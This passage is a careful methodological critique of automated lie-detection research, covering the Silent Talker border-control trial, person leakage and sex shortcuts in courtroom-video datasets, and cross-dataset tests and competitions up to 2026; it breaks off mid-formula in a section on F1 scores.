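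The same effect appeared in real data from 30 people who carried a smartphone during activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. A program identified the activity from the phone's motion sensors. With data from only two people, its error rate was 27% when the researchers split the data by person and 2% when they split it by record. With all 30 people, the error rate fell to about 7% for the split by person and hardly changed for the split by record. Unlike in the suitcase experiment, a person's identity did not determine the answer, because everyone performed all six activities. Training on a person's way of moving was still enough to lower the error.

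Saeb and colleagues also simulated studies of 4 to 32 people, half of them ill, and tested each trained program on ten new people. Splitting by person gave an error rate close to the true one, while splitting by record gave one that was much too low. The gap narrowed as the number of people grew, but was still there with 32 people. Of 62 papers that used phones or wearable sensors for clinical predictions, 28 had split by record. Their median error was 5.6%, compared with 13% in the papers that split by person, though the papers dealt with different medical problems, which may explain some of the difference.

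Max Little, a mathematician who had reviewed the paper for the journal, agreed that programs can learn to identify people but disagreed that splitting the data by person solves the problem. He explained his objections in an exchange with Saeb and colleagues and another reviewer, published as Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*. If each person's measurements form a separate cluster, he argued, leaving someone out removes part of the pattern that the program needs, so the score may be too low. With few participants, the score will also vary widely. Testing on new people also doesn't remove other differences between the groups. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a program can pass the test by detecting age. Little suggested running both kinds of test and treating a difference between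 their scores as a warning.

Saeb and colleagues replied that a diagnosis is always about a new patient, so programs should be tested on new patients. They wrote that splitting by record would let a program diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of the patient's nose. They conceded that even splitting by person overestimates accuracy when developers adjust a program after seeing its results. Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agreed that the split should depend on the intended use, but he advised against very small test sets and recommended holding out 10% to 20% of the data each time.

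The border system would judge people who were not in its training data, so the 96% accuracy figure is irrelevant to its use. Little's objections apply to the 75% figure. Thirty people may have been too few for the network to learn from, scores varied greatly between people, and the truthful and deceptive groups differed in sex and ethnic background.

### The nine held-out pairs

O'Shea and colleagues published the score of every person they held out, along with the person's sex and one of two broad ethnic categories.

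| Run | Truthful participant | Accuracy | Deceptive participant | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man, white EU | 100% | Man, Asian/Arabic | 57% |
| 2 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 50% | Woman, white EU | 36% |
| 3 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 50% | Woman, white EU | 100% |
| 4 | Man, white EU | 90% | Woman, white EU | 100% |
| 5 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 100% | Man, white EU | 10% |
| 6 | Man, white EU | 72% | Man, white EU | 100% |
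| 7 | Man, Asian/Arabic | 100% | Woman, white EU | 100% |
| 8 | Woman, white EU | 38% | Woman, Asian/Arabic | 100% |
| 9 | Man, white EU | 80% | Man, white EU | 60% |

Hardly any of the 18 scores are near 75%. Eight are 100%, and five are 50% or lower. In run 5 the network classified nearly everything as truthful, so it scored 100% on the honest man and 10% on the liar. In run 8 it was biased towards classifying things as deceptive.

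The standard deviation is 24 points for the truthful participants and 34 for the deceptive ones. Dividing these by √9 gives standard errors of 8.1 and 11.4 points. With nine values, a 95% interval extends 2.31 standard errors on either side of the mean, a multiplier taken from the t distribution to allow for estimating the spread from so few cases. The intervals run from 57% to 94% for truthful participants and from 47% to 100% for deceptive ones. They are only a rough guide, because any two runs share at least 28 of their 30 training participants.

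Averaging the two scores in each run gives a mean of 74.6% and an interval of 61% to 89%, so on this rough measure the network performed better than chance. O'Shea and colleagues set out to test whether accuracy was significantly above chance, but they published no significance test.

A border guard would care more about whether the network classifies each person correctly. If the majority of a person's scored material decides their classification, the network classified 13 people correctly and three incorrectly, and two were ties. Thirteen out of 18 has a Wilson interval of 49% to 88%. The nine runs can have tested at most 18 people, so at least 14 of the 32 were never tested. Holding out each person once would have taken only 17 runs.

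### What happened to the "unknown" answers?

The system returns "unknown" if the average score for an answer falls between two thresholds, or if no window shows the face and both eyes. O'Shea and colleagues don't say how many answers were unknown or how they counted them, but the scores in the table give some indication.

If every participant had 13 answers and an unknown counted as an error, each score would be a multiple of one thirteenth. A score of 38% fits, since it is five out of 13, but 90% and 10% do not. They look like nine out of ten and one out of ten. Likewise, 57% is four out of seven, and 36% is four out of 11. The likeliest reading is that the scores are shares of answers and that the researchers left the unknown ones out. (If they were shares of windows, of which each person had thousands, eight perfect scores and so many round numbers would be a strange coincidence.)

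The 75% may be higher because unknown answers were left out. Suppose the man with 90% had nine answers right, one wrong and three unknown. Counting the unknown answers as failures would reduce his score to 69%. If the 96% describes single windows and the 75% whole answers, the two figures also differ in more than how the data were split. Averaging over an answer and dropping doubtful cases normally raises accuracy, so the network may have scored below 75% on single windows from people it was not trained on.

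The researchers also adjusted the thresholds by hand on the suitcase recordings. The network had not been trained on the people in the nine pairs, but the researchers had seen their recordings while tuning the system.

### Guessing by sex

Twelve of the 15 truthful participants were men, as were 10 of the 17 liars. Someone who ignored behaviour and guessed "truthful" for every man and "deceptive" for every woman would classify 19 of the 32 participants correctly, or 59%. Guessing "truthful" for the Asian/Arabic participants and "deceptive" for the white Europeans would also give 19 correct answers. Features like these are called shortcuts because they predict the label in one dataset without being signs of lying.

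The guess by sex works better among the people in the nine pairs. It is right about eight of the nine truthful participants and five of the nine liars, or 13 out of 18 (72%), close to the network's average of 74.6%. A program given only each person's sex would have learned this rule in every run, because the other 30 people always included more truthful than deceptive men (if only by 11 to 10) and more deceptive than truthful women. The guess by ethnic group is right about 11 of the 18.

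The network's scores are consistent with a shortcut of classing women as deceptive and men as truthful. It averaged 87% on the deceptive women but 57% on the deceptive men, and 80% on the truthful men but 38% on the only truthful woman. The scores show no such pattern by ethnic group. With so few people in each category, the difference between the sexes could be chance, and the published figures can't establish whether the network used sex at all.

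The classifier may not have had to infer sex from the face. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019), in *The politics of deceptive borders*, state that sex was one of the 38 inputs. O'Shea and colleagues don't list the channels, but they mention a category called "other" besides eyes, face and face angle. The later dataset of Khan and colleagues has 36 channels for movements and changes in the face, plus attributes for sex and ethnicity, which also makes 38.

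O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the uneven groups might have influenced the network. They also say they had too little training data and had not tuned the classifier. They expected a larger and more varied group of participants to raise accuracy on people the classifier had not been trained on.

### The follow-up studies

Crockett, O'Shea and Khan (2020), in *Automated Deception Detection of Males and Females From Non-Verbal Facial Micro-Gestures*, tested whether men and women show different signs of deception. Their dataset has 86,584 windows, two fewer than in 2018, and 36 channels. It almost certainly contains the same recordings without the entries for sex and ethnicity, so the study adds no new people. Classifiers trained on one sex were more accurate for that sex than a joint classifier. But if these are the same participants, the women's classifier had only three truthful women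 to learn from, and labelling all ten women deceptive would have been correct for seven. Khan and colleagues later described the results as inconclusive because there were too few participants.

Khan and colleagues tested 100 participants, half of them truthful, who answered 12 questions about themselves and a packed suitcase. They don't say whether the original 32 are among the 100, but at least 68 are new. The truthful and deceptive groups were also much better balanced by sex than in the original experiment. Guessing by sex alone would be right for only 54 of the 100, so it can't account for a score in the seventies.

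This time the researchers tested only on people whom the classifier had not seen. They cite the exchange between Little and Saeb's team and warn that a random split would put the same person's data in both the training and test sets and produce high accuracy. In each of ten runs, they trained on 80 participants and tested on the other 20. Two general-purpose methods, a support vector machine and a random forest, averaged 77%, and a neural network averaged 72%. The random forest's results ranged from 72% to 85%, a much narrower spread than in 2018. Treating the 100 people as 100 independent judgements gives an interval of roughly 68% to 84% around 77%.

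This is better evidence than the original experiment, but it gives little reason to expect that more participants would raise accuracy. The neural network, the kind of classifier that produced the 75% result, did no better after training on 80 people than the earlier network did after training on 30. The comparison isn't exact, because Khan and colleagues scored single windows, which is probably harder than scoring whole answers.

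The researchers' main claim is that eye movements carry more information about lying than other facial movements. They ranked the channels using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. This method ignores who was lying, so a highly ranked channel varies a lot but may not separate liars from truth-tellers. Classifiers trained on the top 24 channels did as well as those trained on all 36, but only 16 channels describe the eyes, so at least eight of the top 24 describe something else.

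In their abstract, Khan and colleagues call such observations "pointers for future work" and not scientific conclusions. The entry for *Deception in the eyes of deceiver* in the UK's 2021 assessment of university research makes the stronger claim that the work "confirms" a match between the system's cues and the findings of forensic psychologists.

### Criticisms and replies

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik think it very likely that the 2018 network was overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training participants that don't hold for other people. Each run trained a network with 38 inputs on 30 participants, and the thousands of windows from each person are too similar to make up for the shortage of people. A standard network of the size that did best in the first test has about 800 adjustable weights. One would expect such a network to produce the wide spread of scores seen among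 people left out of training.

Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik also suggest that overfitting explains why the network did better than chance in the pair test, but memorising 30 people normally makes a program worse at judging the other two. If the success was false, more plausible causes are the uneven groups or choices the researchers made using data from all 32 people. The network may also have picked up a weak but real signal. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik then contrast the spread in accuracy among strangers with a spread of only one point in the 96% test. But the ten results behind the one-point spread come from ten sizes of network, not from ten folds, so they don't measure how much accuracy varied between test sets.

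Their objection that nobody tested the classifier on newly recruited people is sound. It also applies to the 2021 study, where the test participants came from the same pool as the training participants and did the same role-play.

Psychologists have also objected that there is no good evidence that micro-expressions reveal lies, so trials on real travellers were premature. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik add that researchers who study micro-expressions typically film at 200 frames per second. The border system used 30, so the briefest micro-expressions, which last a twenty-fifth of a second, would span about one frame.

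The developers answer that Silent Talker looks for microgestures, not micro-expressions. Khan and colleagues accept that psychologists generally find nonverbal cues weak, but point out that this research concerns single cues or human judges, not a program that combines dozens of channels. Minkin and Brandner note that the 2006 paper on Silent Talker used the word "microexpression" and took its definition from Ekman. The developers' argument is still valid, since a combination of cues can be informative when no single cue is, but the accuracy tests are the only evidence that this particular combination works.

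Minkin and Brandner agree that accuracy matters more than consensus about the theory, and argue that a system could be justified without consensus if it outperformed the experts it was supposed to help. They compare the 2018 experiment's 74.6% accuracy with a study in which trained parole officers judged 76.7% of lies and truths correctly, and conclude that the program has no proven advantage. They also object that most participants were male and European, although the system was for people from outside the EU. This objection is stronger than the comparison, because the officers judged different lies told by different people, and a test on at most 18 people can't distinguish 74.6% from 76.7%, or even from 65% or 85%.

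## Can a classifier score well on courtroom videos without detecting lies?

Researchers studying lies with serious consequences have relied heavily on one collection of videos, the Real-Life Trial dataset, which Pérez-Rosas and colleagues released in 2015. It has 121 clips of 56 people, with 61 clips labeled "deceptive" and 60 labeled "truthful". In *AI Lie Detection*, a student project at Stanford University, Ryan counted 17 papers that used the dataset among those reviewed by Constâncio and colleagues. Six of the 17 reported scores above 90%.

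In this dataset, a speaker's sex predicts the label. Someone who called every woman a liar and every man truthful would correctly label 82 of the 121 clips, or 68%. A classifier could therefore do much better than chance without learning anything about lying, and features other than sex could also help it.

### What a verdict proves about a clip

The labels come from verdicts, exonerations and police findings. A guilty verdict means a court was convinced that the defendant committed the crime, but it doesn't show that any particular statement he made was false. In one transcript labelled deceptive, the speaker denies any involvement in a woman's disappearance, then says he phoned a second woman a couple of days later and told her he was married. If the verdict was right, the denial is a lie, but the story about the phone call takes up most of the clip and may be true.

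Verdicts can also be wrong. Some of the truthful clips come from the website of the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, and show people whom courts convicted and later exonerated. Under their own rules, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues would have labelled these people's denials deceptive before the exonerations.

The labels also correlate with a person's role in the case. Many deceptive clips show convicted defendants, while many truthful ones show witnesses or exonerees. A defendant may look tense because she faces prison, whether or not she is lying. The settings differ too. Zhu and colleagues mention that some clips are statements defendants made on television crime programmes, so a classifier could also use lighting or camera position to guess the label.

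*Voting-based Multimodal Automatic Deception Detection* (2023) reports 97% accuracy from courtroom images that included the faces of the audience and other bystanders, and 95% after filtering those faces out. A bystander's face can't show whether the speaker is lying, but it could help a program recognise a trial it has trained on. The two-point difference may also be due to chance.

### Two women with 33 clips

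Ryan found that 21 of the clips show Jodi Arias and 12 show Andrea Sneiderman, defendants in well-known American trials. Together, these two people account for 27% of the dataset. In *Can lies be faked?*, Camara, Maul and colleagues (2022) kept 110 clips of 51 people after removing unsuitable ones, an average of 2.2 clips per person with a standard deviation of 3.5.

This imbalance reduces the effective sample size further. The formula for effective sample size used the same number of clips, m, for every person. If person i has mᵢ clips, the equivalent of m is Σmᵢ²/Σmᵢ, which is the average over clips of the number of clips from the same speaker. For the 110 clips it is about 7.8. The 110 clips then count as only 25 independent ones if the correlation between results on the same person's clips is 0.5, and as 14 if it is 1.

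A classifier can also get the labels right by recognising the speakers. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Deception Detection in Videos*, point out that the same speaker is often deceptive or truthful in every clip. A test that splits the data by clip is therefore open to person leakage, as in the first border-control test.

Even the number of speakers is uncertain. Wu and colleagues counted 58 in a subset of 104 clips, more than the 56 the dataset's creators counted in all 121. If researchers mistakenly list one speaker as two people, her clips can end up in both the training and test data, even when the split is meant to be person-disjoint.

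### Scores from 60% to 100%

The original accuracies of 60 to 75% came from tests that split the data by clip, not by person. They also depended heavily on the method. A random forest classifier reached 76% with hand-coded facial displays alone, but only 50% with all the features. Three people who judged every clip were right 45 to 48% of the time without sound and 54 to 60% with it.

Wu and colleagues divided the speakers into ten folds, so that no one appeared in both the training and test data. Their system combined movement, predicted facial expressions, the sound of the voice and the words spoken, and reached an AUC of 0.877.

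Wu and colleagues define their AUC, 0.877, as the area under a curve of precision against sensitivity, plotted for every possible threshold. Guessing scores about 0.52 on that measure, the share of their clips labelled deceptive. Under the usual definition, an AUC of 0.877 would mean that the program scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truth 87.7% of the time, not that it labels 87.7% of clips correctly.

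The AUC of 0.877 is the highest of 56 results from seven classifiers and eight sets of features. With all the features, the other six classifiers scored between 0.78 and 0.85. Wu and colleagues also asked ten people to judge each clip and used the share of "deceptive" votes as a score, which gave an AUC of 0.81. Averaging ten votes cancels some individual errors, and some viewers may have known how a famous trial ended.

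Krishnamurthy, Majumder and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Multimodal Deception Detection*, also split the data by person but reported an accuracy of 96.14%. Their system used neural networks to reduce each clip's pictures, sound and words to 300 numbers each. A small network then classified the clip from these numbers and the hand-coded expressions. The paper doesn't specify whether the first networks were retrained for each round of cross-validation. If they were trained only once, on all 121 clips, the test labels influenced the features, which is the same error as selecting features before splitting the data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues caution that they can't claim the same performance on larger and more varied datasets.

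Camara and colleagues list even higher scores, including one of 99% and one of 100% from a paper whose method they call vague. Their list doesn't show whether either test was person-disjoint. Papers also use different parts of the dataset, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction from Videos* (2018) kept only 81 clips, while *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2024) kept 108.

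Recent language models score well below these levels when given only the words. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026), accuracy on the trial statements ranged from 56% to 64%, depending on the psychological theory in the prompt and whether the model could consult extra material. Even the best result is below the 68% accuracy possible from the speaker's sex alone.

### The sex shortcut

In *Investigating Computer Vision-Based Approaches in Lie Detection*, Mambreyan counted the clips by sex. Of the 76 clips of women, 64.5% are labeled "deceptive", compared with 26.7% of the 45 clips of men.

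| | Labelled deceptive | Labelled truthful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 49 | 27 | 76 |
| Men | 12 | 33 | 45 |
| Total | 61 | 60 | 121 |

A rule that labels every woman a liar and every man truthful is correct for 82 of the 121 videos. It correctly labels 49 of the 61 lies (80% sensitivity) and 33 of the 60 truths (55% specificity).

Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, tested how well a program could do with this rule. They trained one classifier to recognise a speaker's sex, without using the truth and lie labels, and treated its "female" results on the test clips as lies and its "male" results as truths. They trained a second classifier on the truth and lie labels in the normal way. Both used a description of how points in the picture move, a method that Wu and colleagues had also used.

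The sex-based classifier had an accuracy of 64.6% and an AUC of 59.3%. The normally trained one had a lower accuracy (57.4%) but a higher AUC (69.3%), meaning it ranked the clips better.

Mambreyan's project summary describes a similar comparison using the hand-coded expressions. Across seven types of classifier, the sex-based version was 60 to 65% accurate, and the version trained on lies was 72 to 78% accurate. The summary doesn't state whether the same people could appear in the training and test data. If they could, the classifiers trained on lies might have done better partly by recognising individuals.

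Mambreyan and colleagues found that the Bag-of-Lies dataset was also biased by sex, and that leading methods did no better than chance on an unbiased dataset. Mambreyan and colleagues conclude that bias can explain the results of recent deception classifiers. Their experiments show that a program can get a respectable score from sex alone, but not that published classifiers do so. Sex alone also can't account for the highest scores. On the full courtroom dataset, the sex-only rule has an AUC of 0.68 by the usual definition, well below the 0.877 of Wu and colleagues' system. That system would have needed to use real signs of lying or other shortcuts, perhaps helped by luck and the selection of the best result.

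### Separating expression from identity

In *Identity Unbiased Deception Detection by 2D-to-3D Face Reconstruction*, Ngô, Wang and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent their classifier from using a person's appearance. They removed five clips in which no face was properly visible, cut other people's faces out of the rest, and tested on one person at a time. The classifier was 68% accurate on the remaining 116 clips.

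Their method describes a face with a 3D model. The model starts with an average face and changes its shape using 80 numbers for identity and 64 for expression. Another 80 numbers describe skin colour, 27 describe lighting, and six describe the rotation and position of the head. Separating the two kinds of information takes three steps:

1. An identity network looks at one randomly chosen image of a person and estimates the shape of the face, the skin colour and the lighting.
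2. A second network looks at a short sequence of images and estimates the expression and the position of the head.
3. The system rebuilds the face from both sets of estimates and compares it with the real picture. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference.

The identity network receives only one image, so the second network has to supply the information about how the expression changes from frame to frame. Ngô and colleagues trained this part on other face datasets, then passed only the second network's features to the deception classifier.

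Ngô and colleagues also retested older methods on one person at a time. One automatic method, which had scored 71% and 74% with two types of classifier when its developers split the data by clip, scored 50% and 56%. Accuracy with the hand-coded facial features of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues fell much less, from 70% and 76% to 67% and 71%. Ngô and colleagues obtained only 54% with the movement features of Wu and colleagues, but they used a random forest, which had been the weakest classifier for those features in the original study.

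Removing facial shape doesn't necessarily hide a person's sex, because men and women may differ in how they smile or move their heads. Mambreyan's sex-based classifiers did well using expressions alone, although they may have recognised individuals. Ngô and colleagues published accuracy, precision and recall for each sex, which is enough to estimate how many clips their program got right.

| | Lies flagged | Truths cleared | Program's accuracy | Accuracy of guessing by sex |
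|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34 of 44 | 15 of 26 | 70% | 63% |
| Men | 6 of 12 | 24 of 34 | 65% | 74% |
| All | 40 of 56 | 39 of 60 | 68% | 67% |

The program classified about 79 of the 116 clips correctly, and labeling every woman as lying and every man as truthful would have got 78 right. The program was also much more accurate for lying women and truthful men, with about 58 of 78 clips right (74%), than for lying men and truthful women, with about 21 of 38 right (55%).

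Still, the program can't have relied on sex alone. It flagged 77% of the women's lies and 42% of their truths, and 50% of the men's lies and 29% of their truths. A program that used only the speaker's sex would have flagged lies and truths at the same rate within each sex. The difference could reflect real signs of lying, but it depends on very few people, and Arias's 21 clips alone make up 18% of the test.

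### Classifying people instead of clips

In *Multimodal Deception Detection Using Real-Life Trial Data* (2022), Şen, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues combined each person's clips and gave each person one label, based on the outcome of the trial. They argue that the truth of every clip is hard to establish, and that jurors also have to judge a person over several rounds of questioning. They held out one person at a time for testing, so no one appeared in both the training and test data.

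A system that used some human coding correctly classified 49 of the 59 people counted (83%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 72% to 91%). A fully automatic version correctly classified 43 (almost 73%, with an interval of 60% to 83%). Calling everyone truthful would have been right for 35 people (59%).

The link between sex and deception is also much weaker when people are counted instead of clips. Eleven of the 23 women and 13 of the 36 men count as deceptive, so guessing by sex would be right for only 34 people, one fewer than calling everyone truthful. The strong link among the clips must therefore come largely from a few women with many deceptive clips. Because guessing by sex works so poorly for people, the 83% score is better evidence against reliance on sex than a similar score on clips would be.

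The change of unit may reverse an apparent sign of lying. In 2015, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues reported that truth-tellers blinked repeatedly more often than liars. Şen and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers and used the same hand-coded gestures, reported the opposite. They don't explain the reversal, but one person with 21 clips can dominate a comparison of clips.

Classifying people doesn't solve the problem of role, since a convicted defendant is still in a different position from a witness or exoneree. It also doesn't make the verdict independent of the behaviour being tested, because jurors watch defendants testify and may convict those who look dishonest. A program that predicts verdicts from faces could have learned what jurors distrust rather than how liars behave. Şen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation assumes the verdicts are correct.

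| Study | Cases tested | Person-disjoint? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez-Rosas and colleagues | 121 clips | No | 60–75% accuracy |
| Wu and colleagues | 104 clips | Yes | 0.877 AUC |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | 121 clips | Yes | 96% accuracy |
| Ngô and colleagues | 116 clips | Yes | 68% accuracy |
| Şen and colleagues, partly hand-coded | 59 people | Yes | 83% accuracy |
| Şen and colleagues, fully automatic | 59 people | Yes | 73% accuracy |

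### Controls that expose shortcuts

The simplest control is a baseline that uses only the suspected shortcut. For sex, the count above is enough. For identity, researchers can predict each test clip's label from the same speaker's training clips. If this baseline is nearly as accurate as the deception classifier, the classifier may only be recognising people. In a person-disjoint test, the identity baseline has no training clips of the test speakers, but the sex baseline still works.

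Researchers can also balance the data by sex. There are only 12 deceptive clips of men, so they could keep 12 deceptive and 12 truthful clips of men, and 27 of each for women. Guessing by sex would then be right half the time. But this leaves only 78 clips and doesn't balance roles, settings or the number of clips per person.

A third control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the entire analysis many times. Accuracy should then average about 50%. A much higher average means that information about the test labels is reaching the classifier. If each person has only one label, researchers should shuffle the labels between people so that all of a person's clips still have the same label.

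Shuffling the labels across all the clips can't show whether a program relies on the speaker's sex, because it also breaks the link between sex and the label. Shuffling separately among women and among men preserves that link. Afterwards, 49 of the women's 76 clips are still labelled deceptive, but not the same 49. A program that recognises only sex would score about 68% with either the real or the shuffled labels, while one that detects lies should do better with the real labels.

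Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran a related control, replacing their features with random numbers, and accuracy fell to between 44% and 49%. The final classifier is therefore unlikely to get a high score from noise. But the control doesn't rule out that the classifier used sex, identity, or label information that may have entered the real features during training, because random numbers contain none of these.

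Ryan tested untrained programs on transcripts. Over 100 random splits, the accuracy of the simpler one ranged from 29% to 71%. He suspected the clips were not independent, but with 24 clips in each test, coin tossing would give a similar range. After training, the same program averaged 52% over ten splits, with a best split of 75%. A team that reported only that split could have presented a nearly useless program as a success.

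Camara and colleagues describe the sex imbalance but don't calculate how accurate guessing by sex alone would be. It would be right for 77 of their 110 clips, or 70%. Their network scored 68.6%, and they don't say whether the same people appeared in both the training and test clips.

Researchers still use the dataset. Zhu and colleagues included it in the training data for their 2026 competition. In *AFFAKT*, Ji, Tian and Liu (2024) improved a deception classifier using knowledge from a large collection of facial expressions. They found that deception is associated with negative emotions, as psychological theory predicts, but the same association could appear if defendants are more distressed than witnesses.

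Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *DecepGPT* that small datasets encourage shortcuts, but their main experiments, which use other datasets, include no baseline based on sex or identity. To discourage the system from relying on only pictures or only sound, they train the parts that process each to agree with the system's combined judgement. This would do little against the sex shortcut, because a speaker's sex is usually apparent from both face and voice.

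## Would a larger dataset solve the problem?

A larger dataset would make accuracy figures more precise and give deception classifiers more to learn from. It would help much less if all the recordings came from one television show and the classifier were used at an airport. It also can't make liars behave more differently from truth-tellers than they do. The largest public collection of lies told outside a laboratory includes 1,695 people. A recent program judged about 63% of them correctly, while calling everyone a liar would have been correct for 67%.

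### Three limits on accuracy

Suppose an agency trains a classifier on 32 volunteers who act out smuggling in a laboratory, and it performs poorly on real travellers.

The program may have had too few people to learn from. With 32 volunteers, a program can't easily separate useful patterns from accidental ones. More volunteers would help with that and would also make the test more precise.

The volunteers may also differ from the travellers. Filming thousands more volunteers in the same room wouldn't fix this. To prepare the program for tired families at a land border, the agency needs reliably labelled recordings of such people.

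Finally, facial movements may reveal little about whether someone is lying. If liars and truth-tellers make almost the same movements, even a program with exact figures for how common each movement is in both groups would often be wrong. Data from more participants would bring a real program closer to that level of accuracy, but exceeding it would take different information, such as longer recordings or better questions.

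Each of these limits should affect test results differently. If the dataset has too few people, accuracy should rise as researchers add more from the same source. If the settings differ too much, accuracy should fall in a cross-dataset test, which trains on some datasets and tests on one collected separately. Accuracy also falls in this test if the program relied on a shortcut that the new dataset lacks. If the signal is weak, accuracy should stay low even in a large test on people from the same source.

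### How large the public datasets are

| Dataset | Setting | Participants | Clips | Accuracy of always giving the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-Lies | Laboratory | 35 | 325 | 50% |
| MU3D | Laboratory | 80 | 320 | 50% |
| Box of Lies | Game show | 26 | 1,049 | 82% |
| DOLOS | Game show | 213 | 1,675 | 54% |
| T4-Deception | Game show | 1,695 | 1,695 | 67% |

Two other datasets, MDPE and Low-Stakes Deceit, have 193 and 312 participants. NTU's official page, *DOLOS Dataset for Audio-Visual Multimodal Deception Detection*, lists a median clip length of five seconds, so even a bigger dataset can contain little footage of each statement.

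None of the datasets in the table contains lies with serious consequences. The courtroom collection does, but it includes only 56 people and has the flaws already described.

### What happened with 1,695 people

Huang and colleagues built T4-Deception from the American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, a show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. The dataset covers 565 claimed identities, and two thirds of its clips are deceptive. Each contestant supplies one clip, which rules out the person leakage that inflated earlier scores.

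Their program, DecepGPT, is a language model that also takes in video and sound. It writes a short report on what it finds in the face and voice, then gives a verdict. It was 61% to 65% accurate when trained and tested within one country at a time. The average weighted by number of clips was 63% (interval 61% to 65%). Always answering "deceptive" would have scored 67% in every country.

The program may still have found some signal. Its accuracy and F1 score for the American clips imply that it flagged about 73% of the lies and 51% of the truths, whereas random guessing would flag both at the same rate. The average of its sensitivity and specificity is 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of this difference could come from contestants who look like the person they claim to be, such as a real boxer with a broken nose.

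Accuracy hardly depended on the number of people in the training data. Using three-fold cross-validation, Huang and colleagues trained the American version on about 584 clips and the Bulgarian one on about 34, yet they scored 65% and 61%, respectively. When tested on American contestants, a program trained on all 702 German clips scored 57%, about the same as the 58% scored by one trained on all 51 Bulgarian clips.

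A result based on 51 Bulgarian clips could easily be off by 13 points, so these comparisons can't rule out a moderate benefit from more data. DecepGPT also starts from a model trained on other material, so it needs fewer labelled examples. The clips last less than four seconds on average, so a long interview could still contain a stronger signal even if the result from these clips is weak.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

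In *Benchmarking Cross-Domain Audio-Visual Deception Detection*, Guo, Yu and colleagues compared standard methods on four datasets. They trained on courtroom clips, Bag-of-Lies or MU3D, alone or together, and tested on a dataset left out of training. They used Box of Lies only for testing, because frequent camera changes left only 101 usable clips.

Classifiers trained on one dataset with one type of input, such as facial measurements or the sound of the voice, had an average accuracy of 53 to 55%. Combining face and voice raised the best average to 59%. Training on two or three datasets raised it to 61%, but this was the highest of 72 averages, each for a different combination of inputs and methods. Guo and colleagues found no significant difference between training on two datasets and training on three.

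They also tried a training method that favours patterns shared by all the training datasets. It raised average accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

MU3D is an especially useful test because every participant tells two truths and two lies, so a program that judged people only by their sex or identity would score exactly 50%. Guo and colleagues trained 21 programs on the courtroom clips and Bag-of-Lies, each using a single type of input, and all scored between 49% and 54% on MU3D. With 320 clips, guessing could easily produce any of these scores.

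The most encouraging result came from a program that analyzed the raw sound of the voice. It was trained on the two laboratory datasets and scored 64 to 69% on the courtroom clips, depending on the order of the training data. Programs with other inputs scored 44 to 60%.

Even this could be accidental. A rule that separated high voices from low ones would work much like guessing by sex, which is right for about 68% of the courtroom clips. The reverse rule would score about 32%. Programs that can't detect deception can therefore vary more in accuracy on this dataset than coin tosses would.

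DecepGPT did somewhat better across datasets. Huang and colleagues trained it on two of DOLOS, Bag-of-Lies and MU3D and tested it on the third.

| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| DOLOS | 73% | 63% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 63% | 60% |
| MU3D | 61% | 57% |

DecepGPT's accuracy averaged 60.11% across datasets, while two older methods averaged 53% and 54%. Its accuracy on the courtroom clips was 87.82% when it trained on other clips from the same collection.

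The 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of a new setting alone, because the courtroom collection wasn't one of the three datasets in the transfer test. The table compares results on the same test clips, which is fairer, and shows a loss of 10 points for DOLOS and about 4 for each of the others. But accuracy was only 61 to 63% even with training data from the same laboratory procedure, so a change of setting can't be the main reason it is low.

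The larger fall for DOLOS might mean that the program had learned real habits of game-show liars. It might also have learned to recognise people, since DOLOS has almost eight clips per person. Huang and colleagues used each dataset's official split and don't say whether the same person can appear in both the training and test clips.

### The 2025 competition

*SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition meant to test whether programs work across datasets. Twenty-one teams took part, and the top three had accuracies of 62.4%, 60.4% and 58.9%. These figures are consistent with a final test of 599 clips. With that many clips, the winner's 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 66%, and it would be wider if the clips weren't independent.

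The final round was not a strict cross-dataset test. The runners-up, Lin, Mai and colleagues (2025), report in *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* that its clips came from the test portions of DOLOS and MDPE. They had trained their model on other clips from the same two datasets.

Their method also used the test clips during training, without the labels. It adjusted the network until its internal descriptions of training and test clips had similar statistics and a second network could not easily distinguish them. An airport could do something similar with unlabelled footage of its own travellers. But the method's test score doesn't measure how accurately a finished program would work when a customer installs it in a new place.

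The adjustment raised accuracy from 54.9% to 60.4%, the lowest and highest scores among the twelve combinations of settings that Lin, Mai and colleagues compared on the test clips. Because they reported the highest score, part of the gain may be luck.

In an earlier round, classifiers were trained on other datasets and tested on Box of Lies. The adjustment raised accuracy by 1, 3 or 8 percentage points, depending on the training dataset. The scores are consistent with testing on the cleaned set of 101 clips, where each point is about one clip.

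### What an F1 score of 7.69% means

The winner of the 2026 competition reached 71.35% accuracy and an F1 score of 63.9%. The runner-up had 57.62% accuracy but an F1 score of only 7.69%. The third-place team had 57.22% accuracy and an F1 score of 11.31%.

F1 counts correct answers for only one of the two labels, called the positive label. Let T be the share of all clips that a program correctly gives this label, and E the share of clips it gets wrong. Then:

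F1 = 2T / (2T + E), so T = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

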